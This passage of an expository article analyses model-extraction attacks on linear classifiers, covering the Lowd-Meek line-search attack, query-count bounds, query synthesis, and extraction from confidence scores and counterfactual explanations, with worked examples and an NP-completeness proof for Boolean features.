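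A feature that takes only whole numbers limits how finely the attacker can measure t. If the label changes between moves of k and k + 1, the size of the weight lies between g/(k + 1) and g/k, an uncertainty of about one part in k. Suppose feature 3 takes only whole numbers and the gap is 1.0039, as in the example. A move of 2 leaves the input negative and a move of 3 turns it positive, so the weight could be anything from 0.33 to 0.50.

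A longer step away from the boundary makes the measurement more precise. If the attacker moves feature 2 by 100 units instead of 1, the label changes between moves of 200 and 201, which places the weight between 0.4975 and 0.5001. Features that take only whole numbers therefore need long steps, which a bounded range may not allow. To measure a weight to within 1% this way, the attacker needs a feature that can take at least 100 or so values beyond the starting one. An amount in cents has enough values, but the age of an account in whole years does not.

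The attacker can avoid the problem by exchanging the roles of the two features. Instead of moving feature 2 by a fixed amount and searching along feature 3, the attacker moves feature 3 by a fixed amount and searches along feature 2. Krivcenko and colleagues base their algorithm on this relation. They choose a reference direction p and define a "height function" that gives the distance from an input z to the boundary along p. For a linear classifier the height is

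h(z) = (T − w·z)/(w·p)

so each unit added to feature i changes the height by −w_i/(w·p). Their algorithm evaluates this function on a quantum computer for many inputs at once. An attacker with ordinary label queries can use it too, with one bisection per feature.

In the example, p points along feature 2, so w·p is −1. Raising feature 3 from 1 to 2 moves the boundary point from 0.5 to 1 along feature 2. The height grows by 0.5, so the weight of feature 3 is 0.5. Only feature 2 has to be continuous, and feature 3 needs just two allowed values. The method doesn't need a zero test, because the boundary point doesn't move if the weight is zero.

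The drawback is that every weight now has the same absolute error bound, however small the weight is. If the attacker locates the boundary to within 0.01 along feature 2, the error in each weight can be up to about 0.02 (for a change of one unit). That is 1% of a weight of 2 but 100% of a weight of 0.02. The original line search gives every non-zero weight the same relative precision, which matters most when the weights differ greatly in size.

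Rounding has a similar effect to whole-number inputs, but the attacker may not know about it. If a service rounds amounts to the nearest euro, it labels a slightly different input from the one submitted. The label can be wrong only if rounding moves the input across the boundary, so all wrong labels come from inputs with a small gap. Sharma (2026) calls such a classifier a "margin-tolerant oracle" in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*. It answers correctly whenever the input is far enough from the boundary relative to the input's size. For closer inputs it may give any answer, including different answers to the same question.

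Wrong answers of this kind add little error to bisection. Suppose the classifier mislabels a midpoint within a distance τ of the boundary. The attacker then keeps the half that doesn't contain the boundary, but that half starts at the midpoint, and correct answers further out move the search back towards the midpoint. The estimate is off by at most τ plus the width of the final interval.

A longer step can overcome rounding to a fixed unit, but not floating-point rounding. If the service always rounds to the nearest euro, moving a feature by €1,000 instead of €10 makes the relative error a hundred times smaller. Floating-point arithmetic rounds in proportion to the size of the number, so the error grows with the step and the relative error doesn't shrink.

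Very unequal weights are the worst case for this second type. Sharma gives an example of two classifiers, each with two features and a threshold of zero. One has weights (a, b) and the other has weights (−a, b), where a is much smaller than b. If a is less than half the tolerance, an oracle that uses only the sign of the second feature is an acceptable version of both. An attacker who has only its answers can't tell whether the first feature counts for or against a positive label, let alone measure its weight.

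## How many queries the attack needs

Lowd and Meek prove that the attack takes a polynomial number of queries, but they don't work out the total. They write that they designed their algorithms to be generic and easy to analyse, not to save queries. But the total is easy to count step by step. It depends on the number of features n, the precision ε, and how much the weights differ in size.

### Adding up the steps

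The three-feature example, with ε = 0.04, takes 32 queries. FindWitness uses 2 and the bisection to the boundary uses 9. For feature 1, the attacker uses one query for the zero test (the first move already turns the label positive), two to find that the distance is between 0.5 and 1, and seven to narrow that interval to within 1%. Feature 3 takes 11 queries instead of 10, because the attacker has to try moves of 1, 2 and 4 before the label changes.

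With ε = 0.01, the final bisection takes nine queries per weight. It starts with an interval whose upper end is twice its lower end, and stops when the two ends are within ε/4, or 0.25%, of each other. Each query halves the interval, so after k queries its width is at most 1/2ᵏ of its lower end, and 2ᵏ must be at least 4/ε = 400. The smallest k that works is nine, since 2⁸ = 256 and 2⁹ = 512.

The table adds up the queries needed to attack a classifier with 1,000 features, assuming that the two inputs of the witness are one unit apart and that every other weight is within a factor of two of the witnessed one.

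| Step | Queries | With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a witness with FindWitness | up to n − 1 | up to 999 |
| Bisect to the boundary | log₂(4/ε), rounded up | 9 |
| Test for zero weights | 1 or 2 for each other weight | 999 to 1,998 |
| Find the rough distance | 2 for each other weight | 1,998 |
| Bisect to the final precision | log₂(4/ε), rounded up, for each other weight | 8,991 |

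The attack takes between 13,000 and 14,000 queries in total when FindWitness needs all its steps. Finding the witness by bisection reduces the first row from 999 queries to 10, but this cuts the total by only about 7% because the line searches use most of the queries.

The attacker bisects to the boundary only once, so this step adds little to the total number of queries. If the witness's two inputs were 1,000 units apart instead of one, the attacker would need only 10 more queries, however many weights the classifier has.

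Higher precision also takes fairly few extra queries. Each additional decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more queries per weight. Reducing the error from 1% to one in a million raises the final bisection from 9 queries to 22.

The waiting time grows much more slowly than the number of queries. The line searches for different features start from the same input and don't use each other's results, so the attacker can run them in parallel, with one query per feature in each batch. In the table's example, the attack then takes about 22 rounds: one for the witness, nine to reach the boundary, one for the zero tests, two for the rough distances and nine for the final bisections. A classifier with 100,000 features of similar weight would take the same number of rounds, but each batch would be a hundred times larger.

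### Weights of very different sizes

A small weight costs more to measure because the attacker has to move its feature further. If the weight is a thousandth of the witnessed one, the label changes at a distance of about 1,000, and the attacker tries 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. That takes 11 queries instead of 2 and brings the cost of this weight to 21 or 22. A weight a thousand times larger than the witnessed one costs about the same, because the attacker has to halve the move instead of doubling it. In general, the cost per weight is roughly

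log₂(4/ε) + |log₂(w_f/wᵢ)| + 3 or 4

where w_f and wᵢ stand for the sizes of the two weights. FindWitness tends to stop at a feature with a large effect, so most of the other weights are likely to be smaller, and the middle term is often a few queries.

When the weights vary widely, the attacker can save queries by bisecting on the exponent. Suppose δ = 0.001, so every non-zero weight is between a thousandth and a thousand times the size of the witnessed one. The distance then lies in one of about 20 intervals, each running from one power of two to the next, and bisection finds the right one in at most five queries. For weights of similar size, plain doubling is better because it takes only two queries.

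This trick matters more for the theory than for real classifiers. Lowd and Meek measure efficiency against the number of digits needed to write down the classifier, and note that minimal changes would let them handle scientific notation. In that notation, a weight such as 10⁵⁶⁷⁸ takes only a few characters to write, but reaching it from 1 takes nearly 19,000 doublings. With bisection on the exponent, the number of queries grows only with the number of digits in the exponent, so this is probably the kind of change they have in mind.

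Zero weights need the fewest queries, at two each. If only 50 of the 1,000 weights are non-zero, the zero tests on the other 950 take 1,900 queries, and the line searches on 49 of the non-zero weights take about 600.

### A lower bound from counting

No attack that sees only labels can do much better, because each answer carries at most one bit. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most 2^q sequences of answers. Later queries may depend on earlier answers, but an attacker following a fixed procedure who gets the same answers makes the same queries and reaches the same result. So the attacker can reach at most 2^q results and can distinguish at most 2^q classifiers.

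The labels leave n numbers to find, namely n − 1 weights relative to the witnessed one, and the threshold. If each number can take about 1/ε values that the attacker needs to distinguish, there are (1/ε)ⁿ possible classifiers. The attacker therefore needs at least

log₂((1/ε)ⁿ) = n·log₂(1/ε)

queries. With three features and ε = 0.01, there are 100³, or a million, classifiers to tell apart. Nineteen queries give at most 524,288 sequences of answers, so the attacker needs at least 20.

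Randomness doesn't help much. An attacker who guesses and accepts being right half the time still has to cover half of the possible classifiers, which saves only one query in total. Prior knowledge can help much more. If the attacker knows that the weights are whole numbers from −9 to 9, each has only 19 possible values, and the bound falls to 4.2 queries per weight.

The next table compares the bound with the attack's query counts for weights within a factor of two of the witnessed one. The attack's counts include the queries made by FindWitness and two queries for every zero test.

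| Precision ε | Lower bound per weight | Attack, at most, per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.9 | 27 |
| 10⁻¹² | 39.9 | 47 |

At a precision of 1%, the attack uses about twice as many queries as the bound requires. The difference is about seven queries per weight at every precision in the table, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the attacker recovers more digits.

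About two of those seven queries are needed because the line search uses the stricter precision of ε/4. The zero test takes two more, finding the rough distance takes two, and the witness takes up to one. The rest come from rounding up to a whole number of halvings.

The attacker can avoid most of the extra queries that the stricter precision requires. The algorithm allows an error of ε/4 in the gap and in each distance, but the attacker measures the gap only once. With ε = 0.01, one extra halving in step 2 brings the error in the gap below 0.00125. Seven halvings then suffice for each distance, because they leave an error of at most 1/128, and 1.00125 × (1 + 1/128) is about 1.009, within the 1.01 allowed. For the classifier with 1,000 features, the extra query in step 2 saves nearly 2,000 queries when measuring the distances.

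The zero test and the rough distance aren't entirely wasted either, since they provide information that the simple bound leaves out. Suppose a weight can have either sign and any size from a thousandth to a thousand times that of the witnessed weight. At steps of 1%, there are about 2,800 values to tell apart, which takes at least 11.4 queries. An attacker who bisects on the exponent and uses the seven-halving version needs 13 or 14.

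The attack is least efficient against classifiers whose weights are mostly zero. When 50 of 1,000 weights are non-zero, the attacker needs about 280 bits to identify them and about 330 more to measure them to 1%. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so the lower bound is about 610 queries. Even when it finds the witness in few queries, the attack uses about 2,500 in total, four times the bound, because it tests every zero weight separately.

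### Measurements from 2016 and 2019

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* tested the attack on logistic regression models trained on six two-class data sets. A model with d features has d + 1 parameters: one weight per feature and a constant that acts as the threshold. The experiments varied the query budget from 0.5 to 100 queries per parameter and measured how often the copy disagreed with the original on held-out data and on random inputs. To work effectively, the attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most.

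Two large models account for most of that average. The data sets had 2, 2, 8, 10, 108 and 112 features, so the models had 41 parameters on average and 113 at most. The reported average and maximum query counts are 50 times these numbers. At 50 queries per parameter, the two smallest models took 150 queries each.

The attack worked well with 50 queries per parameter, but fewer may be enough. By the count above, about 45 of the 50 are left for the final bisection, which is enough to find a weight of similar size to a relative precision of about one part in 10¹³. An attacker who could tolerate errors of 1% would need less than a third as many queries.

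Even 5,650 queries were cheap in 2016. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged, they would have cost 57 cents, and at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries they would have cost $2.83. Amazon took about 100 milliseconds to answer each query, so an attacker who sent them one after another would have waited less than ten minutes. (These services also returned confidence scores, which make a much cheaper attack possible.)

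Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, attacked support vector machines with a mix of known and new methods. Oliynyk and colleagues list their witness-finding attack on linear support vector machines at 17 queries per feature. Reith and colleagues' best-known result, which used 854 queries at an estimated cost of $0.09, was copying a regression model for indoor positioning, which returns a number instead of a yes or no.

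The gap between 50 and 17 queries per feature most likely comes from a difference in precision. With 17 queries, about 12 remain for the final bisection, which gives a precision of about 0.1%. The gap doesn't mean that support vector machines are easier to steal than logistic regression models, since the attack treats both as hyperplanes.

Oliynyk and colleagues label both results "exact extraction", but 17 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁷ (131,072) values of a weight, far fewer than a 64-bit floating-point number can take. A copy with weights of this precision may still agree with the original on every input in a test set.

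These measurements are old, but the number of queries doesn't depend on hardware speed or on how the owner trained the model. Recovering a credit score with 112 features takes as many queries in 2026 as it would have in 2016, at the same precision and with the same spread of weights. In 2026, Otto and colleagues still describe the query count of Lowd and Meek's method simply as polynomial.

### The figure of 11 queries per parameter

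Oliynyk and colleagues call the attack inefficient because it takes "at least 11 queries per parameter" to steal a model.

The number comes from the paper's table comparing attacks by queries used per parameter stolen. For a naive Bayes spam filter, the attack used 261,000 queries to steal 23,000 parameters, or about 11 queries per parameter.

Neither number measures the recovery of weights. Lowd and Meek's 261,000 is the median number of queries in an experiment on evading a spam filter with Boolean features. The algorithm searches for a message that passes the filter with as few changed words as possible, and it returns that message but no weights.

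The 23,000 "parameters" are the dictionary words that the simulated spammer was allowed to change. The filter had almost 290,000 features, each with its own weight. Dividing the number of queries by the number of features gives 0.9 yes-or-no queries per weight.

The same table also contradicts "at least 11". Lowd and Meek report a median of 119,000 queries for a maximum entropy filter with the same word list, and Oliynyk and colleagues convert this figure to 5 per parameter. They also label this row "exact extraction", although five yes-or-no answers per weight could distinguish only 32 values of each weight.

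The number of queries the attack needs depends on the precision and on the spread of the weights, so there is no fixed minimum of 11 per parameter. That figure still happens to be a fair estimate for a rough copy. The three-feature example took 32 queries for three unknown numbers, just under 11 for each.

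## Cheaper ways to recover the same weights

At a precision of 1%, the witness-finding attack needs up to 14 queries per weight, and the counting bound is 6.6. So, at least when the weights are of similar size, another attack that sees only labels can save at most about half of the queries. An attack can save many more when the service returns more than a label.

### Retraining where the copy is least certain

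Instead of running line searches, an attacker can train a model on the labels that the target returns. The simplest way is to query random inputs, but most of these lie far from the boundary and do little to locate it. With a single feature between 0 and 1, locating the threshold to within a thousandth takes about 1,000 random inputs, compared with ten queries using bisection. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) show in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that the number of random examples needed generally grows roughly as n/ε, where ε is the share of inputs that the copy may mislabel. A learner who chooses which inputs to label needs only about n·log(1/ε), under certain assumptions about the data.

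Adaptive retraining is one way to choose which inputs to query. The attacker splits the query budget into equal rounds and uses the first for random inputs. After training a model on the answers, the attacker picks new inputs along that model's decision boundary, where it is least certain, queries the target on them, and retrains on everything collected so far. This repeats until the budget runs out.

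Suppose the target is again the classifier with weights (4, −2, 1) and threshold 6, and the attacker's current model has weights (3, −1, 1) and threshold 5. The inputs (1, −2, 0) and (3, 4, 0) both score exactly 5 on the attacker's model. The target scores them at 8 and 4, so it labels the first positive and the second negative. The target's weights must therefore satisfy w₁ − 2w₂ > 3w₁ + 4w₂, which simplifies to w₂ < −w₁/3. If w₁ is positive, the second weight must be negative and more than a third of the size of the first. In the attacker's model it is exactly a third, so the next round of training will increase that ratio.

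*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* compared four attacks: retraining on random queries, retraining on points found by line search, adaptive retraining, and the Lowd-Meek attack. Adaptive retraining did best of the three retraining methods. It took 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the tested inputs. It also beat the Lowd-Meek attack when few queries were allowed, but did clearly worse once there were enough queries for a line search on every feature.

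Adaptive retraining gives a rough estimate of the whole classifier even with few queries, because each label constrains all the weights at once. A line search constrains one weight at a time, so an attacker who runs out of queries halfway has no estimate for the remaining features.

The two methods had different precision targets, however. Adaptive retraining used about 20 queries per parameter. The Lowd-Meek attack used 50 to reach a far higher precision, but would have needed only about 14 if the attacker had chosen a 1% target in advance. Some of adaptive retraining's advantage with few queries may therefore come from how the tested version of the Lowd-Meek attack used its queries.

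Adaptive retraining also has no guarantee like Theorem 5.1. The attacker can measure how often the copy agrees with the target on test inputs, but gets no error bound for any single weight.

### Splitting the set of possible weights

Query synthesis is a more systematic way to choose inputs. It is a form of active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner decides which examples to have labelled. In query synthesis, the learner makes up the examples instead of picking them from real data. People may struggle to label these examples, which can be unrecognizable, but a prediction service will label any input in the right format. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any query-synthesis algorithm is therefore also a model-stealing attack that uses the same number of queries.

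The attacker tracks the version space, the set of weight vectors consistent with the answers so far. Every query divides this set into the vectors that would label the input positive and those that would label it negative, and the answer eliminates one part. The best input splits the set as evenly as possible.

With two features and a threshold of zero, the attacker only has to find the angle of the weight vector. An input gets a positive label if it points less than 90° away from the weight vector. For example, the weight vector (4, −2) points at about −27°.

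| Query | Direction of the input | Label | Remaining directions for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0° | positive | −90° to 90° |
| (0, 1) | 90° | negative | −90° to 0° |
| (1, 1) | 45° | positive | −45° to 0° |
| (0.38, 0.92) | 67.5° | negative | −45° to −22.5° |

With only two features, query synthesis is bisection on an angle. Each query halves the range of possible angles, and after ten queries the range is about a third of a degree wide.

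With more features, the version space is a region on the surface of a sphere. Halving it is harder because calculating its exact centre takes too long when there are many dimensions. Halving a long, thin region along its length may also do little to improve precision, so the attacker should cut across the longest direction.

An attacker can also use this method to avoid wasted queries. If every weight vector in the version space gives an input the same label, the attacker already knows the answer. Otto and colleagues show that a linear program can check this efficiently. Some of these inputs lie well outside the region spanned by earlier queries. In the running example, (2, 0, 1) is positive and (1.5, 3, 1) is negative, so the score falls from the first to the second. An equal step in the same direction leads to (1, 6, 1), where the score falls by the same amount again, so this input must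 be negative too.

The algorithms that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested assume a threshold of zero, but the attacker can get around this by treating −T as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The algorithm may ask for an input x with some other value s for the extra feature. If s is positive, the attacker submits x/s, which has the same label. If s is negative, the attacker submits x/s and reverses the answer. (For s = 0, the attacker has to submit a very large multiple of x instead.)

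### Does query synthesis beat the Lowd-Meek attack?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested two query-synthesis algorithms on linear classifiers. The first, by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), solves an optimization problem to approximate the version space, then constructs an input that shrinks the approximation quickly. The second, by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2017), splits a problem with n features into n − 1 problems with fewer features and combines the results. It also tolerates some wrong labels.

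Geometric error is the distance between the true and the estimated weight vectors when both have length 1. On a data set of handwritten digits with 64 features, the 2015 algorithm reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ with 900 queries. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the queries cost $0.09. The algorithm always finished in under two minutes.

This is close to the best any label-only attack could do. With a threshold of zero, a classifier with 64 features has 63 unknown numbers. Finding each to one part in 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, or roughly 840 queries in total. By the earlier count, the Lowd-Meek attack would need up to 21 queries per weight at this precision, or about 1,340 for weights of similar size. Query synthesis needs about a third fewer queries.

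One reason for caution is that the experiments stopped as soon as the error was small enough, which a real attacker can't check without knowing the true weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping once the estimate barely changed, and reported similar results.

They claim a larger advantage over Lowd and Meek, based on three data sets. The table gives their results for the Lowd-Meek attack, with the number of queries the 2017 algorithm needed for a geometric error of 0.01. The last column is the number of Lowd-Meek queries divided by the slowdown they report. The feature counts come from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in the 2020 version of the paper.

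| Data set | Features | Lowd-Meek queries | Lowd-Meek error | Queries of the 2017 algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine | 13 | 189 | 0.071 | 113 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 940 | 0.162 | 295 |
| Digits | 64 | 1,879 | 0.665 | 717 |

(For breast cancer, their text gives 970 queries instead of 940.)

The Lowd-Meek attack looks worse on both counts, but its errors are suspiciously large. If every weight is within 1% of its true value, the geometric error can't be much more than 0.01. At an error of 0.665, the estimated weight vector points almost 40° away from the true one, so at least one weight must be off by more than 60%.

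Yet the attack used about 29 queries per weight on the digits. Even if a typical weight were a thousandth of the size of the witnessed one, that would leave about 14 queries for the final bisection, enough for an error of about 0.02%, so the number of queries doesn't explain the result. A badly chosen ratio bound could explain it, because the attack sets every weight below the bound to zero, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't state the precision or the ratio bound they used. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the two methods compare when both work properly.

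Their theoretical comparison is sounder. They give the number of queries as O(n·log(1/(aε))) for the Lowd-Meek attack, where a is the size of the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector, and O(n·log(1/ε)) for query synthesis. The extra factor of a appears because the Lowd-Meek attack measures every weight to the same relative precision. With weights of (1, 0.001), an estimate of (1, −0.001) has a geometric error of only 0.002, but the sign of the second weight is wrong. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants a copy for inputs whose features are all of similar size, but one who wants to know how the classifier treats each feature may prefer to make the extra queries.

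The Lowd-Meek attack also needs fewer rounds than query synthesis. In query synthesis, each input depends on all the previous answers, so 900 queries take 900 rounds. The Lowd-Meek attack can run its line searches in parallel, so it takes a few dozen rounds at most when the weights are of similar size.

### Solving equations from confidence scores

Many services return a probability with each label. For logistic regression, the attacker can undo the sigmoid and calculate how far the score is from the threshold:

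w·x − T = ln(p/(1 − p))

This is a linear equation whose n + 1 unknowns are the n weights and the threshold. So n + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others. In the running example, the attacker can query the origin and then set one feature at a time to 1.

| Input | Probability | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.00247 | −6 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.11920 | −2 |
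| (0, 1, 0) | 0.00034 | −8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.00669 | −5 |

The first row's value is −6, so the threshold is 6. Subtracting −6 from the other rows' values gives the weights: −2 − (−6) = 4, −8 − (−6) = −2 and −5 − (−6) = 1. These are the true weights, not a multiple of them, because the probabilities depend on the scale of the weights, which labels alone don't determine.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* ran this attack on the same logistic regression models as the Lowd-Meek attack. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, 50 times fewer than the Lowd-Meek attack. The copies agreed with the targets on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the targets' by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's minimum price in 2016, even the largest model cost less than $0.10 to steal.

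The factor of 50 is about what one would expect, because Amazon returned probabilities with 16 significant digits. Each of these can carry about 53 bits, while the Lowd-Meek attack got only one bit from each label.

The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set. At services that recovered the cost of training through prediction fees, a customer could therefore train a model on a huge data set, extract it with n + 1 predictions, and use it without paying for any further predictions.

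Rounding the probabilities makes the attack less precise. With the five decimals in the table, the second weight comes out at about −1.985 instead of −2, because 0.00034 is a poor approximation of such a small probability. The attacker can avoid most of this error by choosing inputs near the boundary, where the probability is close to 0.5 and changing it by 0.00001 changes the calculated score by only 0.00004. In tests on models with more than two classes, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack's success. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than adaptive retraining from labels.

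In 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned confidence scores, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues listed them for the first three in 2019. But a service can leave them out, and some models don't produce them. A standard support vector machine, for example, has a score but no probability, so an attacker who sees only its decisions has to use label queries.

### Asking for the nearest counterfactual

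Some services explain their decisions with a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €3,000 higher. This answer gives the attacker a point on the decision boundary without a line search.

If the service measures the size of a change by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, it gives away much more. The shortest route from a point to a plane is perpendicular to the plane, and so is the weight vector. In the running example, the closest boundary point to the origin is

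(T/‖w‖²)·w = (6/21)·(4, −2, 1) ≈ (1.143, −0.571, 0.286)

where ‖w‖² = 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. The attacker sees only the last three numbers, but they are in the ratio 4 to −2 to 1. Using them as the weights, the attacker calculates a threshold of 1.143² + 0.571² + 0.286² ≈ 1.714, which is 6/21 of the true one. A single answer has revealed the entire boundary. One label query shows which side is positive. The scale remains unknown, as with labels.

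Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough for any differentiable norm, meaning a measure of distance whose unit ball has no corners or edges. The attacker has to know which norm the service uses, because the change is not always proportional to the weights. For instance, if the service minimizes the sum of the cubed absolute changes, the change from the origin is in the ratio 2 to −1.41 to 1, and the attacker has to square these numbers and keep their signs to get the weights.

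Norms with corners reveal less. Two common ones are the sum of the absolute changes and the largest single change.

| Distance | Counterfactual for the origin | What the attacker learns about the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | (1.143, −0.571, 0.286) | their signs and ratios |
| Sum of changes | (1.5, 0, 0) | feature 1 has the largest weight, and it is positive |
| Largest change | (0.857, −0.857, 0.857) | their signs |

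When the service minimizes the sum of changes, it changes only the feature with the largest weight. A classifier with weights (4, 3, −3) and a threshold of 6 would also return (1.5, 0, 0), so one answer doesn't determine the other two weights. When the service minimizes the largest change, it can change every feature by the same amount.

For these norms, Otto and colleagues show that n + 1 counterfactuals are enough. The first reveals a direction in which the service moves inputs. The attacker then chooses n starting points that include this direction and are linearly independent, which ensures that their counterfactuals determine the boundary. With the sum of changes, the direction is feature 1, so the attacker can start from (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The service returns (1.5, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1.25, 0, 1). All three lie on the boundary, so

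1.5w₁ = T, 2w₁ + w₂ = T, 1.25w₁ + w₃ = T

and the solution is w₂ = −w₁/2, w₃ = w₁/4 and T = 1.5w₁, which matches the target. The first of these points is the same as the counterfactual for the origin, so three queries would have been enough here. The bound of n + 1 is an upper limit, and assumes that the first input the attacker tries doesn't already lie on the boundary.

### Robust counterfactuals and the savings overall

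An applicant who follows a counterfactual exactly ends up on the boundary, where a small change can reverse the decision again. A robust counterfactual leaves a safety margin, because it is the nearest point for which every input within some radius ρ has the new label. An attacker who knows ρ can subtract the margin, but first has to know which side of the boundary the starting point was on. Otto and colleagues therefore count one label query for each robust counterfactual, and conclude that robustness adds a layer of privacy.

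It seems to add little protection, since the extra queries are the easiest kind to make and many services would return the label anyway. Keeping ρ secret wouldn't help much either. With Euclidean distance, the change still points along the weight vector, and the attacker can find the threshold with one line search in that direction.

The next table compares the methods for a model with 112 features, the same number as the largest of the six logistic regression models in the 2016 comparison. The figures for labels assume a precision of 1% and weights of similar size, and the others assume exact answers.

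| What the service returns | Queries needed |
| --- | --- |
| Labels, lower bound for any attack | about 740 |
| Labels, witness-finding attack | up to about 1,600 |
| Confidence scores | 113 |
| Counterfactuals, norm with corners | 113, and 1 label |
| Robust counterfactuals, norm with corners | 113, and 113 labels |
| Counterfactuals, plain or robust, differentiable norm | 1, and 1 label |

Otto and colleagues have a similar table, but their entry for Lowd and Meek is O(log(1/ε) + size(c)), where size(c) limits how large or small the weights can be. This is the number of queries needed to measure one weight. The attack runs a separate line search for each feature, so the total has another factor of n, as in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula. Without that factor, an attack using label queries would seem to need fewer queries than one using counterfactuals under a norm with corners for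 any model with many features, when it actually needs many more.

The results for counterfactuals hold only if the service returns the true nearest point and every feature can take any value. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that services often use heuristics that return a point somewhat further away. The direction of the change is then unreliable. But the starting point and the counterfactual still have different labels, so the attacker can bisect between them to find a boundary point. With n such points in general position, the attacker can solve for the weights as before, using one line search per point.

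Services may also refuse to suggest changes to some features, such as a person's age. If the attacker can still choose the value of that feature in the query, one more counterfactual reveals its weight. Suppose the service uses Euclidean distance but never changes feature 3. For a query at the origin, it returns (1.2, −0.6, 0), so the attacker takes 1.2 and −0.6 as the first two weights and calculates a threshold of 1.8. For a query at (0, 0, 1), it returns (1, −0.5, 1). The first two features contribute 1.5 to the score, so the weight of feature 3 must be 0.3. The weights are again in the ratio 4 to −2 to 1.

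## Boolean and encoded features

Spam filters were the first targets of the Lowd-Meek attack, and most of their features are Boolean, set to 1 if a word is in the message and 0 if it is not. FindWitness still works on these features, but the line searches that normally follow it do not.

### One step in place of a line search

A Boolean feature can only switch between 0 and 1, and switching it changes the score by the feature's whole weight. The answer shows only whether the weight is large enough to close the gap. If a blocked message has a gap of 1 and adding a word gets it through, the word's weight is −1 or lower, but the answer doesn't show how much lower.

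Queries on other messages can narrow this range, but often not to a single value. With n Boolean features there are only 2ⁿ possible inputs, and many weight vectors give the same labels on all of them. Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty (2014), in *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries*, give the example of 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Both rules return a positive label unless x₁ and x₂ are both 0. If the features were continuous, the attacker could tell the rules apart with an input such as (0.5, 0.3), which satisfies the first rule but not the second. With Boolean features, no query can tell them apart, so the attacker can't recover the ratio of the weights.

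The attacker can avoid this problem if at least one feature is continuous, by measuring how far each Boolean feature moves the boundary along it. Suppose a bank's classifier gives the payment amount a weight of 2 per €100 and adds 3 if the payment is foreign. The label then changes at an amount €150 lower for foreign payments, which shows that the weight for being foreign is 1.5 times the weight per €100. This works as long as the amount can vary enough to offset the effect of the Boolean feature. If every feature is Boolean, the attacker can't use this method.

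### Deciding whether a feature has a witness

An attacker who can't measure a feature's weight might still want to know whether the feature matters. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) calls a feature "useful" if changing it alone changes the label of at least one input. For a classifier with two labels, this means the feature has a sign witness. A feature without a sign witness never affects a decision, whatever its weight.

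Lowd and Meek prove (Theorem 5.3) that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete when all the features are Boolean. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

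The proof turns every instance of subset sum, a problem known to be NP-complete, into a question about a witness. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the given whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ add up to exactly a target t.

1. The witness problem is in NP, because anyone who receives a proposed witness can check it by looking up two labels.
2. Given a subset-sum problem, build a classifier with n + 1 Boolean features. The first n weights are s₁, …, sₙ, the last weight is some number e between 0 and 1, and the threshold is t.
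3. Suppose the last feature has a witness. Its weight is positive, so it must be 1 in the positive input and 0 in the negative one. Write s for the sum of the other numbers switched on, which is the same in both inputs. The labels mean that s ≤ t and s + e > t, so s is more than t − e and at most t. Because s and t are whole numbers and e is less than 1, s must equal t. The numbers switched on solve the subset-sum problem.
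4. Conversely, suppose some of the numbers add up to t. Switch on their features. With the last feature off, the score is t, which does not exceed the threshold, so the label is negative. With it on, the score is t + e and the label is positive. The two inputs are a witness.

A fast way of finding out whether a feature has a witness would therefore solve subset sum too. (Lowd and Meek's proof leaves out the fourth step, but the reduction needs it.)

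The table shows an example with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and e = 0.5. It lists the score for each of the eight subsets of these numbers, with the fourth feature off and on.

| Numbers switched on | Off | On | Labels for t = 11 | Labels for t = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.5 | both negative | both negative |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | both negative | both negative |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | both negative | both negative |
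| 8 | 8 | 8.5 | both negative | both negative |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 8.5 | both negative | both negative |
| 3, 8 | 11 | 11.5 | negative, positive | both positive |
| 5, 8 | 13 | 13.5 | both positive | both positive |
| 3, 5, 8 | 16 | 16.5 | both positive | both positive |

For t = 11, the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 1) are a witness, because 3 + 8 = 11. For t = 9 there is no witness, because no combination of the other three weights adds up to 9. The attacker then can't find even the sign of the fourth weight, because any value greater than −2 and at most 1 gives the same 16 labels.

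### Hard even with the weights in hand

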